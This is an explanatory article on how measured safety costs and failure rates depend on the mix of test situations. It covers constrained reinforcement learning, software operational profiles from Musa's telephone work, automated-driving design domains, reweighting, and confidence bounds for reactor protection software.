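# How an estimated per-episode safety cost depends on the mix of episodes it was measured on

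## What a per-episode cost figure averages over

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward based on the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, which measures how many unwanted events, such as collisions, occur or how severe they are. The system must earn its reward while keeping this cost under a limit. The limit usually applies to the expected cost per run, so a single run can have a large cost as long as the average stays under the limit.

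A per-episode cost figure is an average over a mix of situations. A hospital delivery robot tested mostly in quiet corridors and then used in crowded ones can meet its budget in the test and exceed it at work, even though the robot hasn't changed. Software reliability engineers and makers of automated vehicles face the same problem. Each field has a concept that covers part of it, the operational profile in software reliability and the operational design domain in automated driving.

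### The constraint

An episode is one run of a system from a starting situation to an end, for instance a delivery, a trip or a conversation. The standard model of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, credit to Altman's work of 1999. At each step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and incurs a cost $c_t$ of zero or more. In the simulated navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming study, the cost of a step is the number of kinds of violation under way at that moment. In their locomotion tasks it is one whenever the simulated body moves faster than a threshold speed, and zero otherwise. The safety cost of a whole episode $\tau$ with $T$ steps is the sum

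$$C(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t .$$

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the system picks its actions. With $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and $d$ for the cost budget, the CMDP problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)]\le d .$$

The budget limits the mean cost across episodes, not the cost of any single episode. Tetteh and Fleming illustrate this with a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which looks harmless compared with the costly episodes. They are interested in those worst episodes, but the example also shows how the mean can depend on the mix. Suppose the ten costly episodes all come from one kind of situation, and that kind becomes twice as common. The mean doubles to 20. If every kind of episode had a mean cost of 10, changing the mix would not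 change the overall mean. The figure is therefore more sensitive to the mix when costs are concentrated in a few kinds of episode, as safety costs tend to be.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ covers three sources of variation, which show up if one writes out the probability of a particular episode:

$$\Pr(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting situations, $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the chance that the policy picks a given action, and $P$ describes how the environment responds. The developer supplies the policy, which stays the same between testing and use unless someone retrains it. In a test, the tester chooses the starting situations, such as the layouts, routes or opening requests. In simulation, the tester also determines how the environment responds, including how simulated pedestrians walk, whereas on a public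 road those responses come from the real world even during testing. In use, both the starting situations and the environment's responses come from the real world.

A tester can also choose how much of the policy's randomness to include. Tetteh and Fleming run each trained policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout at every reset, and have the policy take its mean action instead of sampling one. The layouts and the environment are then the only sources of chance. This is a reasonable choice, but the mean cost is still an average over the layouts their simulator generates.

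### From single episodes to classes

Nobody can list every possible episode with its probability, so testers group them. Put each episode into exactly one class $k$, such as night trips on wet roads. Let $p_k$ be the share of class $k$, the probability that an episode belongs to it, and let $c_k$ be the mean safety cost of the episodes in it. The law of total expectation then gives

$$J_C(\pi)=\sum_k \Pr(\tau\in k)\;\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)\mid \tau\in k]=\sum_k p_k\,c_k .$$

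This identity is exact, however crude the classes. It is useful because it separates how often a kind of episode occurs from how the system performs when it does, while the single figure $J_C$ combines the two.

The separation is clean only if the classes are defined by features the policy cannot influence. "Trips on which the robot clipped a shelf" is a bad class because its share depends on how the robot drives. "Trips through a blocked aisle" is doubtful for a robot that plans its own route, since a more cautious robot would make fewer of them. "Orders whose usual route has a blockage on it" is a safer choice, and the classes in the following example are meant in this sense.

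Suppose a warehouse robot incurs one point of safety cost for each second it moves within half a metre of a person or an obstacle, and its operator allows an expected cost of 10 per delivery. In tests, the mean cost per delivery was 2 when the aisles were open, 20 when they were busy and 150 when they were blocked. Of the test deliveries, 80% went through open aisles, 18% went through busy ones and 2% met a blockage. The warehouse that buys the robot is more crowded, and the shares there are 60%, 34% and 6%.

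| Aisle | Mean cost | Share in test | Contribution in test | Share in use | Contribution in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| Busy | 20 | 0.18 | 3.6 | 0.34 | 6.8 |
| Blocked | 150 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.06 | 9.0 |
| All | | 1.00 | 8.2 | 1.00 | 17.0 |

The robot passes with an average cost of 8.2 per episode but then runs at 17.0, well over its budget, even though its software and its behaviour in each kind of aisle are the same. Blocked aisles, the rarest class, account for 6.0 of the 8.8 increase, although their share of episodes rose by only four percentage points. Busy aisles add 3.2, and the smaller share of open aisles subtracts 0.4.

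The robot also passed the test by a narrower margin than it seems. Only the open aisles have a mean cost below 10, so the robot stays within budget only because deliveries in open aisles outnumber the others. If blocked aisles rose from 2% to about 3.2% of deliveries, with the ratio of open to busy aisles unchanged, the expected cost would reach 10. A customer who is told only "8.2 against a budget of 10" can't tell that such a small change would use up the margin.

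### Which conditions may occur, and how often

Software reliability engineers call the list of classes with their shares in use the operational profile. It is the set of demands a system meets in use, each with its probability. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, which in the warehouse is a delivery. The idea goes back to John Musa's work on telephone software. The test profile is the mix on which the tester ran the system.

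Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, treat the profile as a probability density over every input a component could receive. They then define the probability of misclassification as an integral over all inputs, in which the density multiplies an indicator that is one where the classifier errs and zero where it does not. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the discrete version for a safety function:

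$$\text{pfd}=\sum_x P_{\text{op}}(x)\,O_F(x).$$

The abbreviation stands for probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails the next time it is called on. $P_{\text{op}}(x)$ is the probability of demand $x$ under the operational profile, and $O_F(x)$ is one if the system fails dangerously on that demand and zero otherwise. Replacing the zero-or-one failure with a graded cost, and the single demand with a class of episodes, gives the sum $\sum_k p_k c_k$ again. Zhao concludes that, for ordinary software, two people can run exactly the same program and have different probabilities of failure, because one of them enters the inputs that trigger a fault much more often than the other.

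The mix of episodes is easy to confuse with the operational design domain (ODD), a concept from automated driving. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", where ADS means automated driving system. Its examples include restrictions of weather, place and time of day, but the definition does not cover how often each condition occurs.

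The more formal treatments don't specify how often conditions occur either. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) represents an operational domain as a set of tuples, each combining values for attributes such as weather or road type. A combination is either in the set or outside it. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which develops a similar concept for farming, reviews the OpenODD standard. That standard lets whoever writes an operational design domain (ODD) choose whether conditions missing from the description count as included or excluded, but each condition is still one or the other.

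Approval tests can also leave out how often each situation occurs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself within its operational design domain at no more than 30 km/h. In the collision tests, the car has to cope with an object in each of several places, such as behind a curve, at the foot of a ramp or in the middle of a parking space. This is a sensible way to check whether the car can handle a ramp, but it doesn't give an expected cost per parking trip because the list of tests doesn't include how often objects lie at the foot of ramps.

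The warehouse robot could have an ODD too: indoors, on a dry floor, in any aisle wider than two metres, blocked or not. All three classes of delivery fall inside it. If only the ODD is known, the expected cost could be anywhere from 2, if every aisle is open, to 150, if every aisle is blocked. Two fleets of the same robot, both operating within this ODD, can have expected costs of 8.2 and 17.0. This is why Zhao asks for probabilities within the ODD of an automated vehicle, "not merely a list of possible scenarios".

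Terminology varies. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) uses the term "ODD distribution", and Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, assigns a probability of occurrence to each class of situation in an ODD. Both are describing an operational profile over an ODD. Using "ODD" only for the set of permitted conditions and "profile" for their frequencies avoids confusion.

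### Reweighting

A tester who learns the shares in use does not have to run the tests again. Reweighting means recomputing the average from the same results, with each class counted as often as it occurs in use. The weight of a class is the ratio of its two shares:

$$w_k=\frac{p_k^{\text{use}}}{p_k^{\text{test}}},\qquad J_C^{\text{use}}=\sum_k p_k^{\text{test}}\,w_k\,c_k .$$

For the robot, the weights are 0.75 for open aisles, 1.89 for busy ones and 3 for blocked ones. If the test consisted of 1,000 deliveries, with 800 through open aisles, 180 through busy aisles and 20 that met a blockage, their costs would add up to 1,600, 3,600 and 3,000, or 8,200 in all. Multiplying each delivery's cost by its weight changes the three sums to 1,200, 6,800 and 9,000, for a total of 17,000, or 17.0 per delivery. The 20 blocked deliveries now account for more than half of the estimate, which is one reason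 reweighted figures can be noisy.

Wiesbrock gives a small example that uses accuracy instead of cost. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another tries it on 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both calculations are correct. Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about three to four, which would make the overall accuracy 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by reweighting their cat and dog results to match that ratio.

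Testers often want a test profile that differs from the operational profile, and this is not a fault as long as someone knows both profiles and corrects for the difference. In importance sampling, which Zhao describes, testers run failure-prone cases more often than these occur in operation so that they see more failures, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Weights can also attach to single episodes, without any classes. The weight of an episode is then its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. If the policy is the same in both, its factors $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ appear above and below the line and cancel:

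$$w(\tau)=\frac{\rho_0^{\text{use}}(s_0)}{\rho_0^{\text{test}}(s_0)}\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{P^{\text{use}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P^{\text{test}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)} .$$

If the environment also responds in the same way in both settings, the product drops out and only the ratio of starting-situation frequencies remains. The tester then needs to know how often each starting situation occurs in each setting, but not how the policy works internally.

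### When the reweighted figure holds

Four conditions have to hold for $\sum_k p_k^{\text{test}}w_kc_k$ to equal the expected cost in use.

1. The policy stays fixed. If someone retrains the system after the test, possibly on a new mix that leads it to learn a different policy, the measured class costs describe a system that no longer exists.
2. Each class has the same mean cost in test and in use. If it does not, the calculation multiplies correct shares by wrong costs.
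3. The test data have overlap with use, which means that every kind of episode occurring in use also occurs in the test. If a class is missing from the test, its weight has a zero in the denominator and its cost drops out of the estimate, however large it is.
4. The tester knows the deployment shares. If they are wrong, the error passes straight into the result: for the robot, each percentage point of deliveries that is really blocked and not open adds about 1.5 to the expected cost.

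The second condition is the hardest to check, because the mix of episodes within a class can change even when the class is defined the same way. Suppose "busy" covers both aisles with one or two people in them, at a mean cost of 10, and aisles full of people, at a mean cost of 40. If the test had twice as many episodes of the first kind as of the second, the class mean is 20, as in the table. If the customer's warehouse has the opposite proportion, the class mean there is 30. The true expected cost is then 20.4, but reweighting on the three classes still gives 17.0.

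Wiesbrock's remedy is to keep splitting classes until the failure rate is likely to be equal across all samples from the same class. He calls this the uniformity hypothesis. He admits that hardly anyone can do this systematically with realistic resources, and advises making the classes as fine as possible. But finer classes hold fewer test episodes each, and some will hold none, so a tester who works towards the second condition can fail to meet the third.

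On the third condition, Wiesbrock wants test data for every combination that occurs in the ODD with non-negligible probability. He attaches this requirement to the reverse calculation, which predicts test results from the profile in use, but the calculation from test to use is the one that needs it, because it divides by the test share. As a check, the average weight over all test episodes should be one. If the tester has a full list of shares in use and the average is 0.97, then 3% of use consists of kinds of episode that the test didn't include. The check can't detect a kind of episode that nobody thought to put on the list.

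The deployment shares have to come from a source other than the test. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for the perception systems of automated vehicles, suggests weather bureaus for rain, visibility and sunlight, and sales statistics for the colours and shapes of other cars, but warns that these frequencies may vary with geography. It uses upper and lower bounds on how often a condition occurs, and Zhao likewise allows sets or intervals of plausible profiles where nobody can defend an exact one. The robot's operator might know only that between 4% and 8% of deliveries will meet a blockage. If the other deliveries are split between open and busy aisles in the ratio 60 to 34, the expected cost is between 14.2 and 19.8. Both ends are over the budget of 10, so the operator can reject the robot without a better count. An interval of 1% to 5% would give an expected cost between 9.9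 and 15.6, which could be under or over the budget, so the operator would have to count blocked aisles before deciding.

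## Telephone software and the first operational profiles

The operator of the warehouse robot had no record of how many deliveries would meet a blocked aisle, but somebody at a company that made telephone systems usually had figures on how many calls of each kind customers made. John Musa, who began working on reliability in 1973 as a software manager at AT&T's Bell Labs, turned figures like these into operational profiles. The idea goes back to a 1987 book by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto. Musa recalls in *The Operational Profile* (1996) that the aim was to make tests as realistic as possible, so that the reliability measured in them would reflect real use. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) gives a systematic way to find the profile and also uses it to decide how much development effort each function deserves.

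### From customers to operations

The early procedure broke down the use of a system in stages. The analyst first sorted the organisations that bought the system into customer groups with similar businesses, then split each group into types of user. Next, the analyst identified system modes, such as normal traffic and overload, because people use a system differently in each. Within each mode, the analyst listed the functions users needed and finally the operations, which are the tasks the finished software performs.

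An operation's share of all use is the product of the shares at each stage leading to it, added up over all the routes that reach it. If hotels account for 30% of the use of an office telephone exchange, reception desks for 60% of the use within hotels, and call transfers for half of the use at reception desks, then transfers by hotel receptionists make up 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%, of all use. Transfers in other businesses add to the total share for call transfers.

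Later teaching material is simpler. Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, go directly from user types to operations. They look for all initiators, meaning anything that can start an operation, whether or not it is a person. A lecture slide, *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), adds external systems and the system itself to the list of initiators. Both use the example of Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service that Musa adapted from a real AT&T project, changing the name and some details to protect the company's data. A subscriber phones in and enters the numbers where they expect to be at different times, and the service forwards incoming voice and fax calls to those numbers. Unanswered voice calls go to the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then to voice mail. The initiators are the subscribers, the system administrators,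 the telephone network and Fone Follower itself.

Musa and Williams advise analysts to list the operations for each initiator, using requirements, manuals and talks with expected users, and to have an expert check the list. As a rough guide, two operations should differ by at least 100 lines of code, so that a test of one is likely to reveal faults that a test of the other would miss. A typical list has between 20 and several hundred entries, and each entry takes about half an hour of staff time. Such a list can cover nearly everything a telephone service does, but it is much harder to cover the requests people send to a language model this fully.

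Analysts can take the frequencies from system logs, field data from an earlier release or a similar product, or the marketing department's figures. Musa, in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, remarks that engineers often don't know how much of this data exists, because it is kept on the business side of the company. Even a new product usually has a business case, and showing a profit in it requires an estimate of how much customers will use each function. If no data exists, analysts estimate the frequencies themselves. Musa and Williams suggest giving a group of rare operations equal probabilities, or using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their guesses after seeing one another's answers.

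Dividing each operation's count by the total gives its share of the profile. If a service handles 100,000 operations an hour and 18,000 of them are answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager, that operation's share is 0.18. *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives the whole profile of Fone Follower. The last column of the table shows how many of 500 test cases each operation would get if testers divided them strictly in proportion to these shares.

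| Operation | Probability | Share of 500 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 90 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 85 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 75 |
| Voice call, pager, answered on page | 0.12 | 60 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered on page | 0.10 | 50 |
| Phone number entry | 0.10 | 50 |
| Audit of a section of the number database | 0.009 | 4.5 |
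| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Recover from a hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

Musa gave fax calls 15% of the test cases. (In the StickyMinds version, they get 85 out of 500, or 17%.) But allotting tests strictly in proportion to use would give none to recovery from a hardware failure, which is at the bottom of the table, although a failed recovery could cut off every subscriber. Musa therefore allots test cases by both how critical an operation is and how much people use it. Musa and Williams would run every operation at least once unless it is both very rare and uncritical.

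The profile also gives no proportions for the kinds of input within an operation. For "fax call", Musa has testers choose among the possible kinds, such as a forwarding number in the local calling area, with equal probability. If nine faxes in ten actually go to local numbers, the test will contain too few of them, and its failure rate for fax calls will be an average over the wrong mix. The warehouse robot's "busy" aisles had the same problem.

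### The failure intensity that comes out

Musa measures reliability by failure intensity, the number of failures per unit of time or of work, such as a million calls. If operation $i$ has probability $p_i$ and fails $\lambda_i$ times per million runs, the failure intensity of the whole service is

$$\lambda=\sum_i p_i\,\lambda_i ,$$

which is the per-episode cost formula again, with operations as classes and failures as cost. The budget has a counterpart as well. In Musa and Williams's version of the example, users can tolerate 200 failures per million calls from the service as a whole. The telephone network uses up 95 of these, the operating system 4 and the hardware 1, which leaves an objective of 100 for the Fone Follower software.

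Suppose, using invented rates, that the software fails 400 times per million on fax calls and 40 times per million on every other operation, and that each operation counts as one call. Under the published profile, where fax calls are 15% of use, the failure intensity is 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × 400 = 94 per million calls, just within the objective. If fax calls were 17% of use, it would be 101, just above the objective. A tester who gave all eleven operations equal time would measure about 73, because fax calls would make up only an eleventh of the runs. Hardware recovery, which happens once in a million operations, would make up another eleventh. Organisations at the lowest level of Musa's five-level scale test roughly this way, dividing their effort equally among all functions except the critical ones.

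Failure intensity falls during testing because programmers repair the faults that the tests reveal. Early in system testing, Fone Follower failed at almost 16 times the rate its objective allowed. In principle the makers could release it once the ratio of actual to allowed failure intensity reached 1, but Musa waits for 0.5 to leave room for statistical error. His chart of the ratio has two marked upward swings as it falls. He writes that such swings usually result from changes to the software or to the probabilities with which the test selects operations. With the invented rates above, a week in which 30% of the test runs happened to be fax calls would give a failure intensity of 148, even if nobody had changed the program.

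Musa judges purchased components by a shorter procedure, the certification test. In his example, the objective is 4 failures per million calls, and failures occur after 187,500, 312,500 and 1.25 million calls. Multiplying each call count by the objective gives 0.75, 1.25 and 5. On his chart, the first two values mean testing should continue, and the third means the buyer can accept the component. Three failures in 1.25 million calls is a rate of 2.4 per million, below the objective, so accepting the component is reasonable, but only for a buyer whose calls resemble those in the test.

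According to Musa, when AT&T applied the whole approach to its International Definity PBX, an office telephone exchange, customers reported a tenth as many problems, system testing took half as long and total development time fell by 30%. Musa is describing his own method, and the figures can't show how much the operational profile contributed because AT&T introduced failure objectives and reliability tracking along with it.

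### Faults that show themselves once in 5,000 years

A program can contain many faults and still be reliable if its users rarely set them off. The best-known evidence comes from Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. As Zhao recounts it, about a third of the faults Adams observed each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. These faults showed up only because many customers ran the same product. Across 5,000 machines, one such fault causes about one failure a year.

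In a calculation Zhao calls illustrative, repairing 100 faults that each cause a failure every 5,000 years of running removes 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures per year. Repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years removes 1/5 = 0.2, ten times as much. A team that measured progress by counting repairs would rate the first job a hundred times higher than the second.

The 5,000-year interval depends on the usage as well as the fault, so the profile also affects which faults are worth finding.

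Musa and Williams show this with a program that has two operations, A with 90% of the use and B with 10%. Each contains ten faults, each fault takes an hour to find and repair, and the team has ten hours. They weight the faults left in each operation by its share of use and add the results. If the team spends five hours on each operation, the total is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it divides the time in proportion to use, with nine hours on A and one on B, the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

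By their arithmetic, spending all ten hours on A would leave 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, which is lower still. But in practice nobody knows beforehand how many faults each operation contains, and a team that never tests B will not find out. Proportional testing is a sensible compromise, although the example might suggest that it is optimal.

### How wrong the figure is when the profile is wrong

Most teams have to estimate at least part of the profile. Only organisations at the highest level of Musa's scale measure it in the field and use the result for their next release. In the StickyMinds article, Musa says that a profile with mistakes in its occurrence rates is still far better than none. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how far off the failure intensity will be.

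Musa (1994), in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*, examined how errors in the occurrence probabilities affect the estimated failure intensity. According to Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, he tested a range of configurations, and in 99.4% of them the error in the estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the probabilities. A probability that is wrong by 20% would therefore usually shift the estimated failure intensity by less than 4%.

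In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego of Purdue University used simulation to test how errors in the profile affect reliability estimates. Instead of real programs, they used random flow graphs, which are diagrams of the branching paths a program can take. Their tool generated the graphs, introduced errors into the profile and computed the estimates. They tried four reliability-growth models, which are curves that predict future failures from the failures seen so far in testing. Two were the standard Musa-Okumoto and Goel-Okumoto models, and the other two were versions of these that also took test coverage into account. With all four, the error in the estimate grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. Chen, Garg and colleagues report the same for the two standard models in *Investigating Coverage-Reliability Relationship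 and Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*. Pietrantuono and colleagues describe the growth as linear, which contradicts the original abstract.

Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs testing accuracy*, used a software system whose faults they knew in advance, so they could compare the models' predictions with the true reliability at each point in testing. They did this under several profiles. Errors in the profile did not heavily affect the predictions, although the size of the effect depended on the accuracy of the testing. Knowing the true reliability is a strength of this design, but they studied only one system.

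These results conflict less than they seem to. For a program that nobody changes, the effect of a profile error follows directly from the formula for $\lambda$. Write $\Delta p_i$ for the true probability of an operation minus the assumed one. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, the differences add up to zero, and any constant can come off the failure rates without changing the result:

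$$\Delta\lambda=\sum_i \Delta p_i\,\lambda_i=\sum_i \Delta p_i\,(\lambda_i-\bar\lambda),$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the plain average of the rates. If all operations fail equally often, every bracket is zero and no error in the profile can do any harm.

A hypothetical service is expected to have roughly Fone Follower's mix of 75% voice calls, 15% fax calls and 10% everything else. In use, voice calls are 70% and fax calls are 20%. The table shows the effect of this error under three sets of invented failure rates, each chosen to give a predicted failure intensity of 100 per million.

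| Failure rates | Voice | Fax | Other | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Slightly unequal | 90 | 130 | 130 | 100 | 102 |
| Very unequal | 10 | 600 | 25 | 100 | 129.5 |

The fax share was too low by a quarter of its true value in all three rows, but the prediction is exactly right in the first, off by 2 in the second and off by 29.5 in the third. The error is also smaller when the operation accounts for a small share of the use. If an operation with 18% of the use fails twice as often as the rest, raising its share by a tenth, to 19.8%, raises the failure intensity by only 1.5%. A profile made up of many small operations with similar failure rates would therefore produce results like Musa's, but a profile with a few operations that have extreme rates would not.

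Thorough testing changes the failure rates themselves. If repairs bring the fax rate in the last row down from 600 to 60, the prediction is 19 failures per million and the actual figure is 21.5. The same profile error then makes the prediction too low by 2.5 failures per million instead of 29.5. This may partly explain why Pasquini and colleagues found that the effect depended on the testing.

But testing that follows the profile can also make the rates more unequal. In Musa and Williams's example, nine hours on A and one on B leave one fault in A and nine in B. If B turns out to have 30% of the use instead of 10%, the weighted number of remaining faults is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4, nearly double the 1.8 the team expected. If the team had split its time equally, the weighted number would have been 5 under any profile, but the program would have been worse. On these numbers, Musa is right that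 a mistaken profile is better than none, as long as A has more than half of the actual use.

The formula is linear in the probabilities, so it can't explain the nonlinear growth that Chen and colleagues found. Their estimates came from models fitted to failures during testing, and a wrong profile changes which failures occur and in what order. The probability of a path through a flow graph is also a product of branch probabilities, so errors at several branches multiply. Either effect could make the growth nonlinear, and both are plausible for real programs, which also have branches and go through repairs.

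Pietrantuono and colleagues conclude that the studies' results differ with the model and the case. They also point out that the studies assume the true reliability is known, whereas a real team would discover the effect of a wrong profile only after long operation. Peter Bishop's scale factors give an advance bound on that effect when software is tested under one profile and used under another. Pietrantuono and colleagues instead treat each class's share of requests as uncertain. They put a probability distribution over possible profiles and update it as they observe requests in use. Like reweighting by class, their method assumes that the mix of requests inside each class stays the same, and they acknowledge that convenient assumptions of this kind may be wrong.

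## Reactor protection software tested under one profile and used under another

Musa's testers recorded failures, so anyone who learned that their profile was wrong could reweight the counts. Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor has to pass its final test without a failure. Every class of demand then has a measured failure rate of zero, so the overall estimate is zero however the classes are weighted. The profile still matters because it affects how high the true failure probability could be despite the clean test.

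A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and trips (shuts down) the reactor when one of them leaves its safe range. A demand is an incident that requires a trip, and each kind of incident, such as a burst pipe, is a class of demand.

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the English coast, has two reactor protection systems. A minister told Parliament that the primary system, which is computer-based, would protect against all faults and that the secondary system would not use computers (Hansard, 1989). *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports that common mode failures, rather than random ones, limited the reliability that engineers could claim for the two systems. In a common mode failure, one cause disables several redundant units at once. A software fault can easily be such a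 cause, since a spare computer running the same program will usually fail on the same input.

*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a plan to test the primary system on a representative set of its equipment, with a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. According to *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016), testers put the system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) was 10⁻³, or one in a thousand. The simulated incidents had to be physically possible, but *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* (May, Hughes and Lunn, 1995) points out that a reliability estimate must also account for the distribution of inputs in operation.

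### What a clean test can support

Suppose that the software has a true pfd of $q$ and that the tests are independent draws from the profile it will meet in use. It passes all $N$ tests with probability $(1-q)^N$. The upper confidence bound is the value of $q$ at which this probability has fallen to a small number $\alpha$, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence:

$$(1-q)^N=\alpha,\qquad q=1-\alpha^{1/N}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}.$$

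If software passes $n$ tests without a failure, the upper bound on its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about $\ln 20 / n$, or $3.0/n$, at 95% confidence. Software with a higher pfd would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. A bound of 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, or 4,600 at 99% confidence. Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, reproduces both figures from IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. If all 5,000 demands at Sizewell B ended in a correct trip, the bound would be 0.0006 at 95% confidence and 0.0009 at 99%.

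The standard sets five conditions for this calculation. The test data must have the same distribution as the demands in operation, the tests must be independent, the testers must be able to detect any failure, there must be more than 100 tests, and none of them may fail. Bishop and Povyakalo think a nuclear plant can meet the last four. The protection system normally resets after each trip, so every test starts from the same state. The correct response to a simulated incident is always a trip, which makes failures easy to recognise. The claim already needs thousands of tests, and after any failure the engineers correct the software and start the series again.

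The tests may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each test's result can depend on the previous one. If the pfd is 0.001 and tests are independent, the software has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 of them. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, their formula gives a 74% chance of passing at the same pfd, because the failures come in a few long runs that the tests may miss. Resetting the system between tests is a good way to prevent one result from affecting the next, but the tester still has to choose the simulated incidents independently.

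The standard's figures hold for any distribution of inputs, but they apply only to the distribution the software was tested under. Ladkin wrote his paper after a reliability expert mistakenly claimed that the figures are valid only if all inputs are equally likely. He imagines an urn with one ball for each time the program ran, white if the run succeeded and black if it failed, with the input written on the ball. Common inputs appear on many balls. Someone who draws balls at random, putting each one back, and never sees a black one can bound the proportion of black balls, whatever the mix of inputs. Another plant's urn would hold the same inputs in different proportions, so draws from the first urn don't bound the proportion of black balls in the second.

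### A trip program under three kinds of input

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, measured how a change of profile affects a program of this kind. The program, TRIPV, came from an earlier reliability experiment. It calculates a reactor's power from several sensor readings and decides whether to trip. Bishop ran it for 10,000 cycles under each of three distributions of random sensor readings. All values were equally likely under the uniform distribution, most readings fell near the middle of the range under the normal distribution, and readings near the two ends were more likely under the inverse normal distribution.

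He starts from a bound for software whose makers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A fault that causes a failure in a proportion $\lambda$ of tests has a chance of $\lambda(1-\lambda)^T$ of staying hidden for $T$ tests and then causing a failure in the next one. This chance is small when $\lambda$ is large, because the makers have probably already found and repaired the fault, and also when $\lambda$ is tiny, because the fault rarely causes a failure. The chance is highest at $\lambda=1/(T+1)$, where it is just below $1/(eT)$, with $e$ about 2.718. A program with $F$ faults therefore has a failure probability below $F/(eT)$ on the next test. For 12 faults and 10,000 tests, this bound is 0.00044.

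The bound holds only while the profile stays the same. To adjust it for a new one, Bishop divides the program into segments, which are stretches of code without branches. Segment $j$ has $L_j$ of the program's $L$ lines and runs $q_j$ times per cycle in the test and $q_j'$ times per cycle in use. He multiplies the bound by the scale factor

$$S=\sum_j\frac{L_j}{L}\,\frac{q_j'}{q_j}.$$

One of his small examples is a program with a main segment and two branches, each ten lines long. In testing, 99% of runs take the first branch and 1% take the second, but in use the runs split equally. The first branch then runs about half as often as in the test and the second runs 50 times as often, so the scale factor is (1 + 0.505 + 50)/3, or 17.2. If the program were instead tested with an equal split and used at 99 to 1, the factor would be (1 + 1.98 + 0.02)/3, which is exactly 1.

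For TRIPV, Bishop calculated a factor for each combination of test profile and operational profile.

| Test profile | Used with normal inputs | Used with uniform inputs | Used with inverse normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 114.86 | 345.97 |
| Uniform | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Inverse normal | 6.17 | 3.20 | 1.00 |

If the software is tested on normally distributed inputs and then used on uniform ones, the bound loosens by a factor of 115. If it is used on inverse normal inputs instead, the factor is 346, and the bound for 12 faults rises from 0.00044 to 0.15. If it is tested on uniform inputs and used on normal ones, the bound gets slightly tighter, because normal inputs lead to shorter paths through the program on average, so less code runs and fewer faults are reached.

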